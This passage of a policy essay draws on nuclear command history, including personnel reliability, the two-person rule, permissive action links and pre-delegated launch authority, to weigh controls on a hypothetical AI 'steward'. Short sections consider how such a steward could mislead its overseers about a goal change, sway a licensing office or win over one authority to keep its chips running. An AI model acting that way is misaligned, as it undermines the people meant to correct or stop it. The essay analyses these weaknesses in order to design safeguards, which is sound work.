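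The programme is now much smaller. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by the congressional audit office, GAO, counted 10,603 people in it at the end of 2016. The number fell partly because the Air Force had moved its security forces, 36,464 people, to a separate reliability programme linked to their permission to carry weapons. Reviews in 2014 had found the old arrangements too complex, with inspections so frequent and intrusive that units concentrated on passing them.

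Four cases connected with the submarine base at Bangor, Washington, show where the screening was weak. Between January 1989 and January 1990, a young marine killed himself on guard duty at the base, and three Navy men committed murders. Two of the three were technicians who helped control submarine missiles. All four men had been certified, and Abrams reports that recent reviews had found no problems.

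Some of their colleagues had seen warning signs. The marine had talked about suicide, but the men who heard him told investigators that he was always joking. One of the technicians drank heavily, carried an unauthorised handgun and said he would have no problem killing anyone. None of this reached the supervisors. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) quotes a Pentagon official as saying that supervisors rarely learned of problems from peers' reports. At the time, the Pentagon was drafting a directive that would require people to report one another.

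This matters for the two-person rule because the rule relies on the same people to watch each other. Someone who sees a stranger open a panel will probably raise the alarm, but it is harder to report a friend for drinking, and the friend may be the more likely danger.

### When two people share a reason

Suppose, using an invented figure, that each of two officers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to take part in an unauthorised act. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance that both are willing is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million, which is why a second person looks so valuable.

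Now suppose that 5 per cent of the cases have a cause that affects both officers at once, such as a forged order or a grievance that runs through the unit. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, one event or influence that defeats several safeguards that planners had counted as independent. If *p* is each person's chance of being willing and *b* is the share of cases with a common cause, then

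chance that both are willing ≈ *b* × *p* + ((1 − *b*) × *p*)²

The first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The second, the chance that both officers are willing for separate reasons, is less than 1 in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, roughly fifty times higher than if the two officers' willingness were independent. If one officer is willing, the chance that the other is too is now about 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000.

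Adding people hardly helps. The table assumes that a common cause affects everyone whose consent is needed.

| Share of cases with a common cause | Two people, chance per million | Three people, chance per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |

Adding a third person makes the system a thousand times safer if each person's failures are fully independent, but reduces the risk by only about 2 per cent if 5 per cent of those failures have a common cause. Cutting that share to 1 per cent reduces the risk far more than adding another person does. Designers should therefore work on keeping the key holders independent before they consider adding more.

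No one knows the real share for launch crews, but it is unlikely to be zero. Officers on a crew go through the same training and screening, so a problem that the screening misses in one officer may well be missed in the other. Drug use can spread through a unit, and in a 1980 survey that Abrams cites, 27 per cent of American military respondents said they had used drugs in the previous month. A crisis frightens everyone at the same time, and it may also weaken the screening. By 1991 the Pentagon described the reliability programme as a peacetime one whose procedures might be impractical in war. Dumas (2001) argues more generally that moving responsibility from individuals to groups does not by itself protect against error, illness or malevolence.

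Two guards can share a motive. In October 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot and killed her in New Delhi. Both were Sikhs angry about the Indian army's assault on the Golden Temple that June. Anyone who assumed the two men were independent would have underestimated the chance that both would turn on her.

This helps explain several details of the Air Force's rules. Votes must come from separate launch centres, whose crews cannot see each other. Before the Air Force runs an electronic launch test on a missile site, a two-person team makes a "last-look" inspection to confirm that the ignition cable is disconnected and the safety pins are in. Nobody who helped prepare the site may be on that team, since people who have made a mistake together all tend to overlook it.

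### Do extra guards make each other careless?

The arithmetic so far rests on the assumption that adding a second person doesn't change how the first behaves. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, challenged this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about nuclear security forces. Besides common-cause failures, he describes two ways a backup can backfire. One is social shirking, in which each guard takes less care because somebody else is on duty. The other is overcompensation, in which managers who believe they have a safe system run it harder or take more risks with it. Sagan adds that every new guard is also a potential traitor, so hiring more guards can raise the danger if one insider is enough to let thieves in.

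This last argument applies to some tasks and not others. Adding a second person makes betrayal harder when both must act, as with launch keys, because a traitor has to get past the other person. But if either can cause the harm alone, as with two guards who each have a key to the same gate, adding a second person gives an outsider one more candidate to bribe. The two-person rule tries to ensure that every dangerous task requires both people. It fails when the second officer hands over a code to save time, because the first can then act alone, even if the second is still watching.

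High-reliability theorists are more optimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous technology with very few serious accidents, including air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. On a carrier's deck, where aircraft land every minute or so among fuel and munitions, many people watch the same operation, and even a junior sailor may stop it. The researchers found that these overlapping checks worked because crews trained constantly and leaders rewarded people who admitted mistakes. On this view, shirking results from poor management, and a good organisation can prevent it.

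The two sides disagree mainly about how often real organisations make redundancy work. The Bangor cases support Sagan, since the overlapping observers were there and kept quiet. Later trouble at the Minot and Malmstrom air bases also involved groups rather than individuals acting alone. But carrier crews have an advantage over missile crews because they launch and recover aircraft every day and soon learn which checks have become lax. A missile crew may spend an entire career without seeing a real order or a real attempt at sabotage. Someone asked to stop an AI system once in a generation would be in the missile crew's position, and would need regular drills to keep the role from becoming a formality.

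### Two-person checks on AI

AI companies already use a version of the rule to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy of it. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to the weights among its measures in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that store the weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file.

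This is close to the nuclear rule for handling a critical component. It makes theft harder for one dishonest employee, or for an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. It gives less protection if the same intruder controls both accounts, or if the second person approves every request without reading it. A launch officer has to be in the room, but an engineer who approves requests from a laptop twenty times a day can easily start approving whatever the first engineer submits.

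Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act applies the two-person rule to decisions based on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match can do the most harm in those settings. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date of application, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this class of system to December 2027 at the latest.

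The word "separately" rules out one official signing under another's name without looking. But both officials may examine the same blurred photograph and the same high confidence score from the same software. If the software has picked out a stranger who closely resembles the suspect, both are likely to make the same mistake. The check would be stronger if the second official had to judge the match before seeing the score, or had evidence from another source.

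In both examples, the rule covers a single event, such as opening a file or acting on a match. A superintelligent steward would make decisions continuously, and requiring two officials to approve every one would defeat most of the purpose of having it. Two-party control over the weights could stop a thief from copying the steward, but it would not prevent the steward itself from making bad decisions.

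The rule is better suited to the override itself. Changing a steward's goals, restoring its powers after a suspension and replacing its software are separate acts, and each could require two people. The Air Force's definition is demanding, because each member of the pair must be able to spot a wrong act in the task at hand. If two engineers installed a change to a steward's goals and neither could tell what it would do, they would satisfy a rule that required two signatures, but by the Air Force's standard each would be working alone. If both relied on the steward to explain the change, a wrong explanation could be a common cause of both their mistakes.

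## Permissive action links

The two-person rule works only if the right people are standing next to the weapon. At some NATO airfields in 1960, one young American soldier with a rifle stood between an allied pilot and an American nuclear bomb. The permissive action link addressed this problem by putting part of the barrier inside the weapon, as a lock whose code could be held by someone far away.

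### One sentry on a runway

By the late 1950s the United States kept nuclear weapons in several European countries to deter a Soviet invasion, many of them intended for allied aircraft and missiles. American law required the United States to keep possession of these weapons in peacetime. In late 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, inspected 15 nuclear weapons sites in eight countries. Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them as an adviser.

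*Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) recounts Agnew's memory of an airbase in West Germany. German fighter-bombers stood ready with American nuclear weapons on board, and the German pilots had virtual control of the weapons. Agnew asked the American guard what he would do if the pilots ran out and prepared to take off without permission. The soldier was unsure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs. In another version, the soldier said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

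Both versions depend on memories from long afterwards, but records from the time support the general picture. In a closed 1962 session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, its chairman, Chet Holifield, called the American role at such bases "just a token custody". He worried about spies and saboteurs, and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in a country with an unstable government. Missiles that needed an American officer's key did not reassure him either. The National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) reprints his remark that the Italians could hit the officer with a blackjack and take the key.

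Engineers had already invented a suitable switch to prevent accidents. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) traces it to accident prevention work at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. A missile warhead can carry a sensor that keeps it unarmed until it detects the forces of flight, but a nuclear demolition charge stays where soldiers put it and has no flight to detect. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, designed an electromechanical switch that closed only when it received a particular series of pulses from outside. Agnew had heard about the switch before the inspection, and afterwards he realised it could also control who was able to use a weapon.

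### Kennedy's order

President Kennedy stopped sending more nuclear weapons to allied forces while his advisers studied the problem. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains his eventual order, National Security Action Memorandum 160, and a technical review by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

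1. Stop a single mentally disturbed person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Stop American or allied forces from using weapons without authority during a crisis or in battle.
4. Make sure that an organised group or a foreign power could not use a weapon it had seized.

He thought existing measures already achieved part of the first aim. The last aim could not be achieved without more research, because it required a weapon that would destroy itself if somebody tried to bypass the lock. He then estimated the cost of five programmes for installing the equipment already available.

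| Option | Weapons covered | Estimated completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs on allied alert aircraft | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| 2 | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| 3 | The same, with those British systems | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| 4 | Option 3 plus American forces' weapons committed to NATO, except those based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
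| 5 | Option 4 plus American weapons in Britain and on carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

On June 6, 1962, Kennedy chose the fifth option, which meant locking weapons against American forces as well as allied ones. This went further than Holifield's committee had wanted.

Wiesner also pointed out that the hardware did not determine who held the combination, which could be any level of command. The balance between "always" and "never" therefore depended more on that choice than on the lock. If a distant headquarters held the combination, nobody at the base could arm the weapon without a message. If the American officer at the base held it, the weapon would be as ready for use as before, and about as exposed to that officer's misjudgement. Commanders could also move the combination down the chain as a crisis grew.

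The US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the European programme the highest national priority in March. Missiles on American soil were less urgent, and in August the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed any decision on locks for the Minuteman force until a feasibility report was ready.

### Why commanders resisted, and what changed their minds

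The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough already. Their strongest argument was about communications. In September 1962 General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who was about to take command of NATO forces, conceded to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon. But he did not want American troops to find their weapons "inoperative" because a nuclear explosion had destroyed the headquarters that held the code.

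This fear was reasonable, because the inspectors had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. Holifield, who had pushed for the locks, agreed with Lemnitzer that they could cause needless delay on American ships, where no ally had access to the weapons.

Officers also disliked what the locks implied about them. During the studies that led to Kennedy's order, the services insisted on changing the name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link", which suggested allowing an action instead of dictating one. The first equipment sent to Europe had trouble with its batteries and chargers, and Stevens recalls that two Sandia engineers who went to help met extreme resentment from some of the military. But the suspicion of officers had some basis. A general who had served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command,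 later said he had worried that Power "was not stable" and could have launched his force on his own.

The generals came to accept the locks because they wanted to place battlefield weapons near the front. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, concludes that they valued being able to do so without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use the weapons. Commanders could also spread weapons over many sites, making it harder for an enemy to destroy them all at once. Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee that later in the Cold War, PALs protected weapons at remote sites near potential battlefields.

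So the Joint Chiefs had been partly wrong, since a lock could improve both safety and readiness. But dispersing more weapons once they had locks reduced the gain in safety. If, to use invented figures, a lock removes nine-tenths of the risk of unauthorised use from each weapon, and commanders respond by putting ten times as many weapons in exposed places, the total risk is unchanged. Sagan's warning about overcompensation applies, although the commanders had military reasons for dispersing the weapons and were not simply careless.

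A reliable way to stop an AI system could have the same effect. A government that would hesitate to let an AI steward run its power grid might agree once engineers had installed a shutdown mechanism. The overall effect on people's safety would depend on how much more they then entrusted to the steward.

### From combination locks to twelve digits

The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) defines PALs as "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls" on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "supplements" is accurate, because guards, custody rules and paired officers all remained. Public sources agree on the broad sequence of PAL designs but differ on some details.

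| Type | Code length | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | Blocks a socket, a circuit or access to the controls; two people can each know part of the combination |
| Category A | 4 digits | An electromechanical switch for missiles, which the crew opens with a portable device |
| Category B | 4 digits | For bombs; works from the cockpit, and lets crews relock the weapon or change the code |
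| Category C | 6 digits | Disables the weapon after too many wrong codes |
| Category D | 6 digits | Accepts several codes, including some for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | A longer code and stronger protection against tampering |

Locks that accept several codes give commanders more choice. A headquarters can release one group of weapons and leave the others locked if the groups use different codes. Training codes let crews practise without handling real codes.

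The value of a longer code is easy to calculate. Someone who knows nothing about an *n*-digit code and has *t* tries will guess it with probability

*t* ÷ 10ⁿ

If the lock allows ten tries (an invented figure), the chance of guessing the code is 1 in 1,000 with four digits and 1 in 100 billion with twelve.

When a code is split between two people, each has fewer combinations to guess. With one early lock, each of two custodians knew two of the four digits, which left 100 possibilities instead of 10,000. Ten guesses would give a dishonest custodian a 1 in 10 chance of opening it. If each custodian knew half of a twelve-digit code, ten guesses would give a 1 in 100,000 chance. Splitting a short code is therefore weak protection unless the partner is watching or the lock limits the number of tries.

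Cryptographers have since found a better method, secret sharing. It divides a key among *n* people so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while a smaller group learns nothing useful about it. That would suit a k-of-n threshold for an AI override, where holding one share should not bring a person closer to acting alone.

### A weapon that disables itself

Someone can defeat a PAL by finding the code or by bypassing the lock. Bypassing worried the designers more, because early PALs did little more than interrupt the weapon's wiring. In 1961, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory stopped looking for an indestructible lock and set out to make the weapon useless if anyone tampered with it. By 1964 they had shown that this could work. In later designs, tampering or entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon until a factory rebuilds it.

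This choice makes sense when the weapon's owner can accept losing one weapon but not letting a thief use it. It makes the "always" requirement harder to meet. A clumsy technician might disable a good weapon, and an enemy who could trigger the mechanism from outside could disarm it, so the protective layer must also resist outside triggering.

The internal design of permissive action links (PALs) is secret. Bellovin, a computer security researcher who has never held a clearance, tried to infer it from public documents. His main hypothesis is that a PAL controls switches, protected by a tamper-resistant skin, on the path that carries electrical energy to the detonators. He also considered whether the weapon might store its timing instructions in encrypted form, but found no published evidence for it. He concludes that he still knows nothing definite about how PALs work, and hopes that they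 work as claimed.

Stevens describes how engineers at the laboratories tested PALs by playing the attacker, a practice called "blackhatting". Sandia sent an early PAL switch to the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking service, whose staff spent about two weeks trying to find its code and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the group that had built the switch, was not satisfied and eventually found a way. Between 1963 and 1965 Sandia also paid two outside organisations to attack newer designs. Independent testers were valuable, but Kane's success suggests that close knowledge of the technology was at least as valuable. A test of an AI shutdown mechanism probably needs both outsiders and insiders as attackers, since a failed attempt by capable outsiders is weak evidence that insiders would fail too.

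Sandia also insisted on keeping use control separate from the devices that prevent accidents, with different hardware and engineering teams. The last safety barrier should stay in place until the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target, but for readiness, crews should unlock the PAL as soon as they receive a proper order. A single device doing both jobs would have to open when the order arrived, so the weapon would lose its protection against accidents while it was still on the ground.

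### The code that proves an order and the code that opens a weapon

The PAL code, which unlocks the weapon, is separate from the president's card and from the codes that crews use to check an order, though people often conflate them as "launch codes."

A crew uses an authentication code to check that an order is genuine, while a PAL code unlocks the weapon itself. Someone who forged a convincing order might deceive a crew, but the weapon would stay locked if the message lacked the right PAL code. Someone who stole a PAL code could arm a weapon in their possession without any order. Separating the codes gives an intruder two problems to solve, though it helps less if the same message or safe contains both codes.

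The two kinds of code can also have different holders. Bellovin found that encrypted copies of PAL codes are fairly widely distributed, including at air force bases, while access to the codes that authorise an attack is more restricted. He speculates that the authorising message might contain the key needed to decrypt the PAL codes.

The same split would arise in an AI override. A certified legislative vote could prove to technicians that an order to stop an AI steward was genuine, but whoever held the credential that made the steward comply could use it without a vote.

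### The navy and Britain

The US Navy kept its missile submarines free of permissive action links (PALs) for decades, partly because no foreign troops had custody of the weapons and nobody was likely to capture a submarine at sea. Radio contact with a submerged boat is slow and uncertain, so a lock that needed a code from shore could leave the missiles useless after an attack. Launching also takes the cooperation of much of the crew. The navy did use PALs on some weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, when it brought them ashore.

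These reasons address the risk of theft better than the risk of a crew acting together. A submarine's crew lives in isolation for months and, without a lock, has everything it needs to fire. By 1997, according to Bellovin, the navy had added a use control system to its submarine missiles, and crews now need a code from outside the submarine. Some accounts call this system a PAL, but it appears to control the launch equipment rather than the warhead.

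Britain relied on military discipline instead of PALs. In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, recommended PALs for British weapons. The Royal Navy replied that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders. The Royal Air Force never fitted them either. Crews armed the service's last nuclear bomb, which was retired in 1998, with a key much like a bicycle lock's. As far as is publicly known, a British missile submarine can still launch without a code from shore if enough of its crew take part.

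Pride was one argument for doing without a lock. Another was that Britain is small, and one attack could destroy every headquarters that might send a code. The crew would then be unable to retaliate with a locked weapon. But without a lock, Britain has to trust the crew completely when outsiders are least able to check on them.

The Soviet Union turned down an American offer of PAL technology in 1971, saying it preferred "people watching people who watched still other people", although it later used electronic locks of its own. People will accept a lock only if they trust its designer, and Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American locks would contain a hidden switch for turning their weapons off.

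### What made the locks useful

Bellovin draws two lessons for computer security. Designers should understand exactly what problem they are solving, and they should find the one path that every use must take and block it.

The disputes over PALs show how much a lock's value depends on whom it is meant to stop. Holifield wanted to stop allies and saboteurs, Kennedy's order also covered American units, and the Royal Navy rejected a device aimed at officers it trusted. A lock that is excellent against one of these groups can be worthless against another. If the base commander has the combination, for example, the lock may stop a thief but not the commander. A code of eight zeros, which the former launch officer Bruce Blair said the Air Force used on Minuteman missiles until 1977, would stop hardly anyone who knew about it.

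The second lesson applies unusually well to nuclear weapons. A modern warhead cannot explode as designed unless electrical energy reaches its detonators, so engineers know where a barrier has to go. A lock on the storage bunker door would be easier to build but would not protect the weapon once it was outside.

Wiesner also recommended building an electronic lock into all future weapons, "so that the option of a permissive link would always exist". Adding locks to finished weapons was awkward. His emergency programme had no suitable equipment for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon, and it fitted other weapons with temporary mechanical locks, many of which were still in use in 1981.

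The last lesson is to keep the code away from whoever holds the weapon. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but it could not launch the missiles because they depended on codes and a command system that Russia controlled. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give the weapons up. The locks probably were not the only reason, and with enough time a technically advanced state might have replaced them. But because of the locks, Ukraine did not automatically gain control of the missiles when it gained control of the territory.

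### Licences for AI chips

Since 2025 several researchers have proposed a comparable lock for the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI. The chip would work only while it held a valid licence, a short digital message that an outside authority had signed. Each licence would expire after a fixed time or amount of computing. James Petrie's 2025 design for an "embedded off-switch" spreads thousands of small security circuits across each chip, and each circuit checks for a genuine, fresh licence. A related design puts the chip and a monitoring processor inside an enclosure that protects against tampering. The Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025, would require only a way to verify where exported chips are.

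These licences would use digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create, so the chip would contain nothing that could be used to issue a licence. A retired chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency said that Kennedy's 1962 memorandum led the agency to invent this branch of cryptography, but Bellovin looked for proof and found the connection unclear.

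A licence lock would work best against someone who has the chips but no right to use them. If a smuggler stole a shipment, the chips would stop working when their licences ran out. A government could also withhold renewals from a company that ignored an order to halt a large training run. If a steward ran entirely on licensed chips, refusing to renew the licences would eventually stop it, even if the data centre's operators sided with it. A legal right to dissolve the steward would then be enforceable, as long as the licensing authority was truly independent.

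It would be much less useful against a licensed operator doing something harmful. Like a PAL, a simple licence does not check purpose, so it cannot distinguish medical research from weapon design. More elaborate proposals would have the chip verify some facts about the computation, such as its size. But size is a poor guide to purpose, and a harmful decision by a steward might take no more computing than a good one.

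The lock also could not correct a steward. Withholding a licence stops everything running on the chip, but it cannot change the steward's goals or undo what the steward has already done. If hospitals and power companies used the same chips, the key holders would have to either tolerate the steward or shut down services that people needed, unless the licences distinguished the steward from those services.

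The largest difference from a nuclear weapon is that a warhead can explode only through its own detonators, while an AI system's weights can run on many machines. Manufacturers have already sold millions of chips without such a lock, and a licensing scheme could control only the chips included in it. The scheme would become more useful as older chips wore out, if the main manufacturers in every important country adopted it. Wiesner's advice to build locks in early is therefore more pressing for chips than it was for bombs, because his government owned every weapon it wanted to lock.

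Chip makers have raised objections similar to Lemnitzer's. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, argued in August 2025 that built-in kill switches would give hackers and hostile states a permanent weakness to exploit. A failure at the licensing office could also stop honest users everywhere from running their chips, just as the loss of a headquarters could have left American troops with weapons they could not use. Longer licences would reduce that danger, but they would let a forbidden system run longer after the authority decided to stop it. Several regional authorities with separate keys would avoid a single point of failure, but a steward would then need to win over only one of them to keep some of its chips running.

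Foreign buyers would have the same worry as Pakistan. If the United States alone signed the licences, another country's hospitals, banks and armed forces would depend on American permission to keep their computers on. Sharing the signing power among several states would make the scheme easier to accept, but those states would have to agree on when to use it.

Keeping the key separate from the system it controls is also harder with a steward than with a bomb. A warhead cannot influence the headquarters that holds its code, but a steward could influence the licensing office if the office used it to manage computers, screen staff or advise on renewals. The office would need people and equipment that did not depend on the steward, and would have to keep them even in years when nobody saw a reason to refuse a licence.

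## Authority delegated in advance and automatic launch

A weapon that needs a code or an order from the capital is useless if an enemy destroys the capital first, a danger known as decapitation. Destroying a whole arsenal takes hundreds of warheads, but killing a president may take only one, so a state that leaves the launch decision to a single person gives its enemy a reason to strike that person first.

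An attack may destroy a state's buried headquarters and kill its leaders' named successors. To prepare for this, states can write the launch order in advance, build a machine to transmit it, or let subordinates act if they lose contact with their leaders. In Fresh Air's *'Nuclear War Planner' Reflects On The Cold War* (2017), Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, called advance delegation "almost essential". He said that without it, one bomb on Washington would paralyse American retaliation.

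Pre-delegation gives subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. It makes an attack on a country's leaders less attractive. But a frightened commander who wrongly judges that the conditions have been met could start a nuclear war without the president's consent.

### Eisenhower's instructions

President Eisenhower first allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States in 1956. He approved wider guidelines in May 1957, but officials did not finish turning them into orders until late 1959. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), the orders went to the heads of the Atlantic Command, the European Command and Strategic Air Command. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson,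 summarised the rules in a 1964 memo that the National Security Archive later obtained.

| What the enemy does | What a commander could order | Duty to consult the president first |
|---|---|---|
| Sends bombers or submarines against the United States | Nuclear attacks on them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas | None |
| Attacks major American forces abroad | Nuclear attacks on the "hostile forces", but not on Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack | Every effort that did not endanger his command |
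| Attacks the United States itself | An attack on Soviet territory by Strategic Air Command | Only if he could not reach the president could he act alone |

The authority in the middle row was probably the riskiest, because the enemy did not have to use nuclear weapons first. Burr (2001) points out in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* that if Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the commander in Europe could have started the nuclear war himself.

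Eisenhower tried to keep the authority he delegated narrow. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020) describes a February 1957 version of the authorization that excluded minor attacks, limited commanders to the number and size of weapons they needed, and required an immediate report to the president. The final order to Strategic Air Command, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, confined nuclear use to "circumstances of grave necessity". The authority ended as soon as the commander could reach the president or a successor, and he had to make sure he did not assume it "through accident or misinformation".

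Terms such as "major" still left a lot to the commander's judgment. At a meeting in December 1958, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Eisenhower asked whether a commander would decide, if a submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. He also cited Japanese aircraft's sinking of the American gunboat *Panay* in China in 1937 as the kind of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major attack. The deputy defense secretary promised that each commander would get separate, specific instructions, and Eisenhower dropped the subject.

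He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. He said that giving the power to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he opposed any further delegation without his specific approval.

The order to the Atlantic commander covered the case in which Washington stopped answering. According to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, he had to identify every possible means of contact beforehand and then use them. He could assume that the United States had been attacked only after establishing that communication was impossible.

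How much silence proves depends on how often the link fails for ordinary reasons. Let *a* be the chance of an attack on a given day and *s* the chance of an ordinary breakdown, and suppose that an attack would certainly cut the link. Then

chance that silence means an attack = *a* ÷ (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance on any day and that ordinary faults silence the link on one day in ten. An attack would then be the cause of about 1 silence in 1,000. Even if faults silenced the link as rarely as attacks occurred, a commander who took silence as a sign of attack would be wrong half the time. Trying every channel helps because all of them are much less likely to fail together by chance.

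### What Ellsberg found in the Pacific

In 1959 and 1960 Ellsberg toured American command posts in the Pacific as a consultant to Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded all US forces there. He recalled in Democracy Now!'s *The Doomsday Machine* that headquarters lost contact with one another for part of every day. He also found that Felt had passed his authority to use nuclear weapons to the Seventh Fleet, whose commanders had passed it further down.

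At Kunsan in South Korea, Ellsberg met an officer who had 12 aircraft, each with a bomb roughly seventy times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The officer said he would send the planes off if he thought they were in danger. The pilots were supposed to circle at a meeting point and come home unless they received an order to attack. When Ellsberg asked whether they would come home, the officer said he thought most would, then added that if one went ahead, "they might as well all go".

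The drills made this more likely. Carnegie Endowment (2018) recounts Ellsberg's observation that pilots ran their engines during practice alerts but never took off, so a pilot who was in the air might well conclude that war had begun. Ellsberg also found that the Pacific forces had no coded message for cancelling an attack order. The Atlantic commander's instructions, however, told him to warn his aircrews that he might recall them, so somebody in Washington had seen the need for such a message.

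The evidence for what happened below Felt in the chain of command is mainly Ellsberg's memory. He gave his secret nuclear papers to his brother, who hid them in a rubbish dump, and a tropical storm scattered them in 1971. But *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977), from the New Zealand newspaper The Press, records that he told reporters much the same story that year. The government was still keeping Eisenhower's instructions secret then. When it released them two decades later, they confirmed what Ellsberg had said about the top commanders.

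If Ellsberg is right, Felt broke the rule Eisenhower had wanted, but for a sensible reason. An enemy could kill him or cut him off as easily as it could the president, so the reason for giving him the authority was also a reason for him to pass it on.

### Kennedy, Johnson and "Furtherance"

Ellsberg says he briefed Bundy on the delegation during the Kennedy administration's first month. Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises.

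By January 1963, Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defense secretary, had turned against Eisenhower's instructions delegating nuclear authority to commanders in advance. He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and thought that only the president should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions, which Johnson understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

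The line of succession was also muddled. According to an aide's notes from Johnson's briefing that month, the power would pass to the vice president and then to McNamara. But the country had no vice president at the time, and the Speaker of the House was next in line by law. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, thinks the officials assumed that military command ran from the president to the defense secretary.

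Voters did not know about the delegation. When Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the 1964 election, raised the issue of commanders' authority over nuclear weapons, Johnson denied that he had delegated any. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

By 1968 the instructions had the code name "Furtherance". On October 14 Defense Secretary Clark Clifford told Johnson what they required if an attack killed the president or left him missing: a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China. This applied whichever of them had attacked, and even if the attack was small or accidental. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* list three changes that Clifford recommended:

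- Commanders could retaliate against one country instead of both, and on a limited scale.
- They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.
- They would receive two documents instead of one. The extra document summarised American agreements with other countries about nuclear weapons.

"This was dangerous," said Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy. The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

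At the December 1958 meeting, Eisenhower asked about China, and the deputy defense secretary told him only that the wording did not rule out attacking it. During the following decade, China and the Soviet Union became bitter rivals, and NATO gave up the idea of an automatic nuclear response to a conventional attack. The standing orders did not reflect either change until Johnson's last months in office. Burr could not find out why it took so long. Secrecy may have contributed, since even people who wrote top-secret studies of vulnerable communications could not discuss the orders freely.

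Public records do not show whether President Nixon altered the instructions. Bruce Blair's research indicates that some form of pre-delegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. Its present status is secret.

### A letter in a submarine's safe

In Britain, each new prime minister writes the order in advance, in identical handwritten letters to the captains of the country's four missile submarines. A captain may open his letter only after establishing that an attack has destroyed the British government and that neither the prime minister nor a chosen deputy can give orders. The checks reportedly include whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The usual accounts mention four possible instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under an ally's command.

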